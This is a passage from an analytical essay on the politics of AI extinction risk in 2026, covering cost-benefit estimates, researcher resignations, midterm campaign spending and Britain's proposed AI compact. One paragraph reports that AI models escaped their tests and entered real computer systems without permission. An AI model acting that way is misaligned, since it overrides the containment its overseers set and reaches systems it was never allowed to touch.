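The dispute about AI is less damaging than that, because even the sceptical forecasters thought the chance of extinction was about one in 260. How much the disagreement matters depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose a measure would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction, and a life is worth $7 million, as in the cost-benefit test for preventing catastrophes. At the experts' 3 per cent, the measure would be worth $693 billion to 330 million Americans. At the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, it would be worth $88 billion. A $100 billion programme would therefore be worthwhile only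 on the experts' estimate. A reporting rule that cost $50 million would be worthwhile on both, even if it were a hundred times less effective. These conclusions stay the same if the benefits are discounted at 3 per cent a year for fifty years.

Experts' disagreement about how likely an AI catastrophe is may partly explain why modest laws have passed while moratoriums have not. A politician can support incident reporting without deciding which experts are right, but people who want to pause AI development first have to persuade politicians that the risk is high enough to justify it.

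Experts who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about the remedy. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade companies to stop advancing AI or to help the most responsible company stay ahead. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people signed. By then, Anthropic had become the largest donor to the campaign for AI safety laws. A legislator who wanted to follow the advocates' advice would have to choose between the two sides.

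### The resignations of September and October 2026

The largest surge of public attention came in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because AI might cause human extinction. He had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years. According to PBS, he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

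Coxon had a good answer to the common suspicion that such warnings are a way of advertising how powerful a company's product is. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he said he had resigned two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he no longer gained if its value rose. Two employees who stayed backed him in public. Fortune (2026) quotes Hubinger, who wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction.

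Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the heads of several AI companies then called for a slowdown, which kept the story in the news. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

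Other researchers had resigned over safety before Coxon, but their departures drew far less notice. One difference was that Coxon's resignation followed two disclosures that summer. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, within about a week of each other, that models had escaped from their tests and got into real computer systems without permission. Those incidents were probably the focusing event. They gave people a concrete example of losing control, and Coxon offered an insider's account of where it might lead. Both companies had already paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring before the resignations.

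### What the midterm campaign money bought

AI companies and their critics both spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups, some of which want more regulation and some less. Much of that money had not been spent on campaigning by election day. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts recorded campaign spending at $27.9 million by groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million by those that want stricter rules.

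| Group | Main donors | What it wants | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | One federal law that overrides the states | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic and its staff | Binding rules for the leading laboratories | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI industry money a liability | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

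The campaign's most expensive race was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City, where Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two groups spent a combined $21.3 million on his candidacy, 42 per cent of their total spending on primaries. Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres.

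Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the industry attacked him, and that the backlash nearly won him the seat. If he is right, the attacks backfired, and the donors may have reached the same conclusion. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

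Democrats were winning almost everywhere in November, which complicates some advocates' reading of the results as a victory for AI safety. The party gained more than 40 House seats, and nine of the ten candidates whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed were Republicans. Public First's record helps separate the two explanations because it backed candidates from both parties. Of those Gage lists, all four Democrats won, including Wiener, and four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI regulation had decided these races, the Republicans should have done better.

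The polling is also ambiguous. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but more cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' success partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests.

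Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also finds that opposition to data centres helped to shape some important races. But people who object to a data centre are usually thinking of electricity bills, water and noise, and they reached their view without experts' warnings about extinction. Similarly, the residents who opposed nuclear interceptors in their suburbs did not rely much on theories of deterrence. In 1969 their anger gave scientists who opposed missile defence a chance they would not have had alone, and advocates of AI safety may now have a similar chance.

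Congress could go beyond paying attention and pass a binding rule in 2027. The day after the election, Hashim expected the Democrats to have as many as 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. He predicted that a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models would pass within months. Trump, who revoked a much milder rule in 2025, could veto it, and the Democrats will not have enough votes to override a veto by themselves.

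### The British prime minister's change of course

In the summer of 2026, when Andy Burnham was about to become prime minister, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham. By September, Burnham had promised to put it at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact".

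He proposed four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how companies manage those risks. The public should have reason to trust that AI is a force for good, with criminals and other bad actors unable to use it.

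Burnham named his sources, which is unusually direct evidence that experts influenced him. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute said it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also said there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham said his intervention had come from the institute, the leaders of AI laboratories and other heads of government. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend.

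The letter cannot have started the change, because he had made his G20 promise more than two months earlier. The institute's advice over the autumn may have started it, but there are other possible causes. A cyberattack that the government thinks was AI-assisted had hit the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. Officials had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A parliamentary committee had published similar principles two weeks earlier, and its chair, Liam Byrne, asked the question. A politician about to announce something controversial also has good reason to say that experts asked for it.

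The cyberattacks explain the urgency of Burnham's announcement better than its content. They were enough to justify the stronger defences he also announced, but they have little to do with AI systems that build their successors without human help. Concern about such systems came from specialists and reached Burnham through an institute that Sunak had founded after the warnings of 2023, and Burnham gave his predecessor credit for it. Haas's theory of epistemic communities predicts roughly this pattern, in which experts take government posts after one crisis and are there to advise in the next.

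Burnham's announcement is an official statement backed by some funding. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the budget set aside £500 million for work that includes testing advanced models and defending schools and hospitals from cyberattacks. He did not propose a law to bind AI developers. The compact would need agreement from the United States and China, which have both continued to compete after signing earlier declarations about AI safety.

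### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction have received too much attention. Müller and Spielkamp argue that the subject is convenient for AI companies because it does not threaten their profits. If AI stays under control, the companies lose nothing, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, a company can fund safety research, look responsible and avoid answering for harms it already causes, such as discrimination and the emotional manipulation of users.

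The companies' behaviour partly supports this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the statement on extinction in 2023, and his company opposed SB 1047 a year later. Warning about a danger in general terms carried little risk for him. But if extinction warnings simply served the industry, its investors would have had no reason to spend millions opposing candidates who took those warnings seriously. Anthropic is harder to judge because it builds the technology while paying for campaigns in favour of rules. Such rules might burden smaller competitors more, although the laws in California and New York put most of their duties on the largest developers.

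The other half of the criticism is that people and institutions have limited attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harms or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group remained much more concerned about the immediate harms.

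This is good evidence that the public can worry about both at once, but weaker evidence about governments, where attention to an issue takes staff, money and time for debate. Müller and Spielkamp, who are mainly concerned with governments, point out that in 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. A fellow working on one subject isn't working on another, although free help may also let a senator do more in total.

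Recent laws offer mixed evidence for the critics' concern. The EU kept its rules for the most capable models while postponing those meant to protect job applicants and borrowers, as the critics had feared. But companies pushed for that delay to lower their costs, and the scientists who warn about extinction had not asked for it. In California, Newsom signed a law to protect children and other users of companion chatbots two weeks after he signed SB 53.
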